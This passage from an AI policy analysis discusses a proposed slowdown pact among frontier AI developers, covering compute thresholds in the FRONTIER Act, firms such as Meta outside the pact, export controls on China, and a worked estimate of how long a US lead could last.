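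Lawmakers can also exempt small firms from the paperwork. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on transparency, audits and incident reporting, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests requiring developers that want antitrust protection to regularly release capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk tests. This would help smaller firms, though nobody can recall an open model if a danger appears later.

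Neither measure removes the suspicion completely. Firms that agree to improve their products more slowly can save on research while charging the same prices, as members of an ordinary cartel would. Evaluators could check whether the firms put the computing power they save into safety work. If they don't, customers are paying the same prices for slower improvement with no gain in safety.

### Firms outside the pact

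An agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would leave out Meta, which signed the White House Accord but rejects a joint slowdown. The others could not force it to join. Amodei wants legislation because he thinks one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. A federal law would bind Meta, but not DeepSeek or other Chinese developers.

To slow Chinese competition, Amodei wants the United States to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and protect American models from theft and copying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that these measures and the existing American lead leave room for reasonable precautions.

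How much American developers can slow down depends on the size of their lead and how well export controls work. Suppose they are six months ahead and cut their speed by half. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they catch up after 12 months, and the Americans give up six months of progress. If export controls hold the Chinese to three quarters of full speed, they need 24 months to catch up, and the Americans can give up 12 months of progress. That would be just enough for the "extra year" that Amodei hopes for. The estimate could be too low, because Chinese firms that copy American models would have less to copy during a slowdown.

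Export controls may also make the third step of his plan harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers". The two governments have nevertheless agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Both sides can use it without first settling the dispute over chips, though it doesn't slow AI development on either side.
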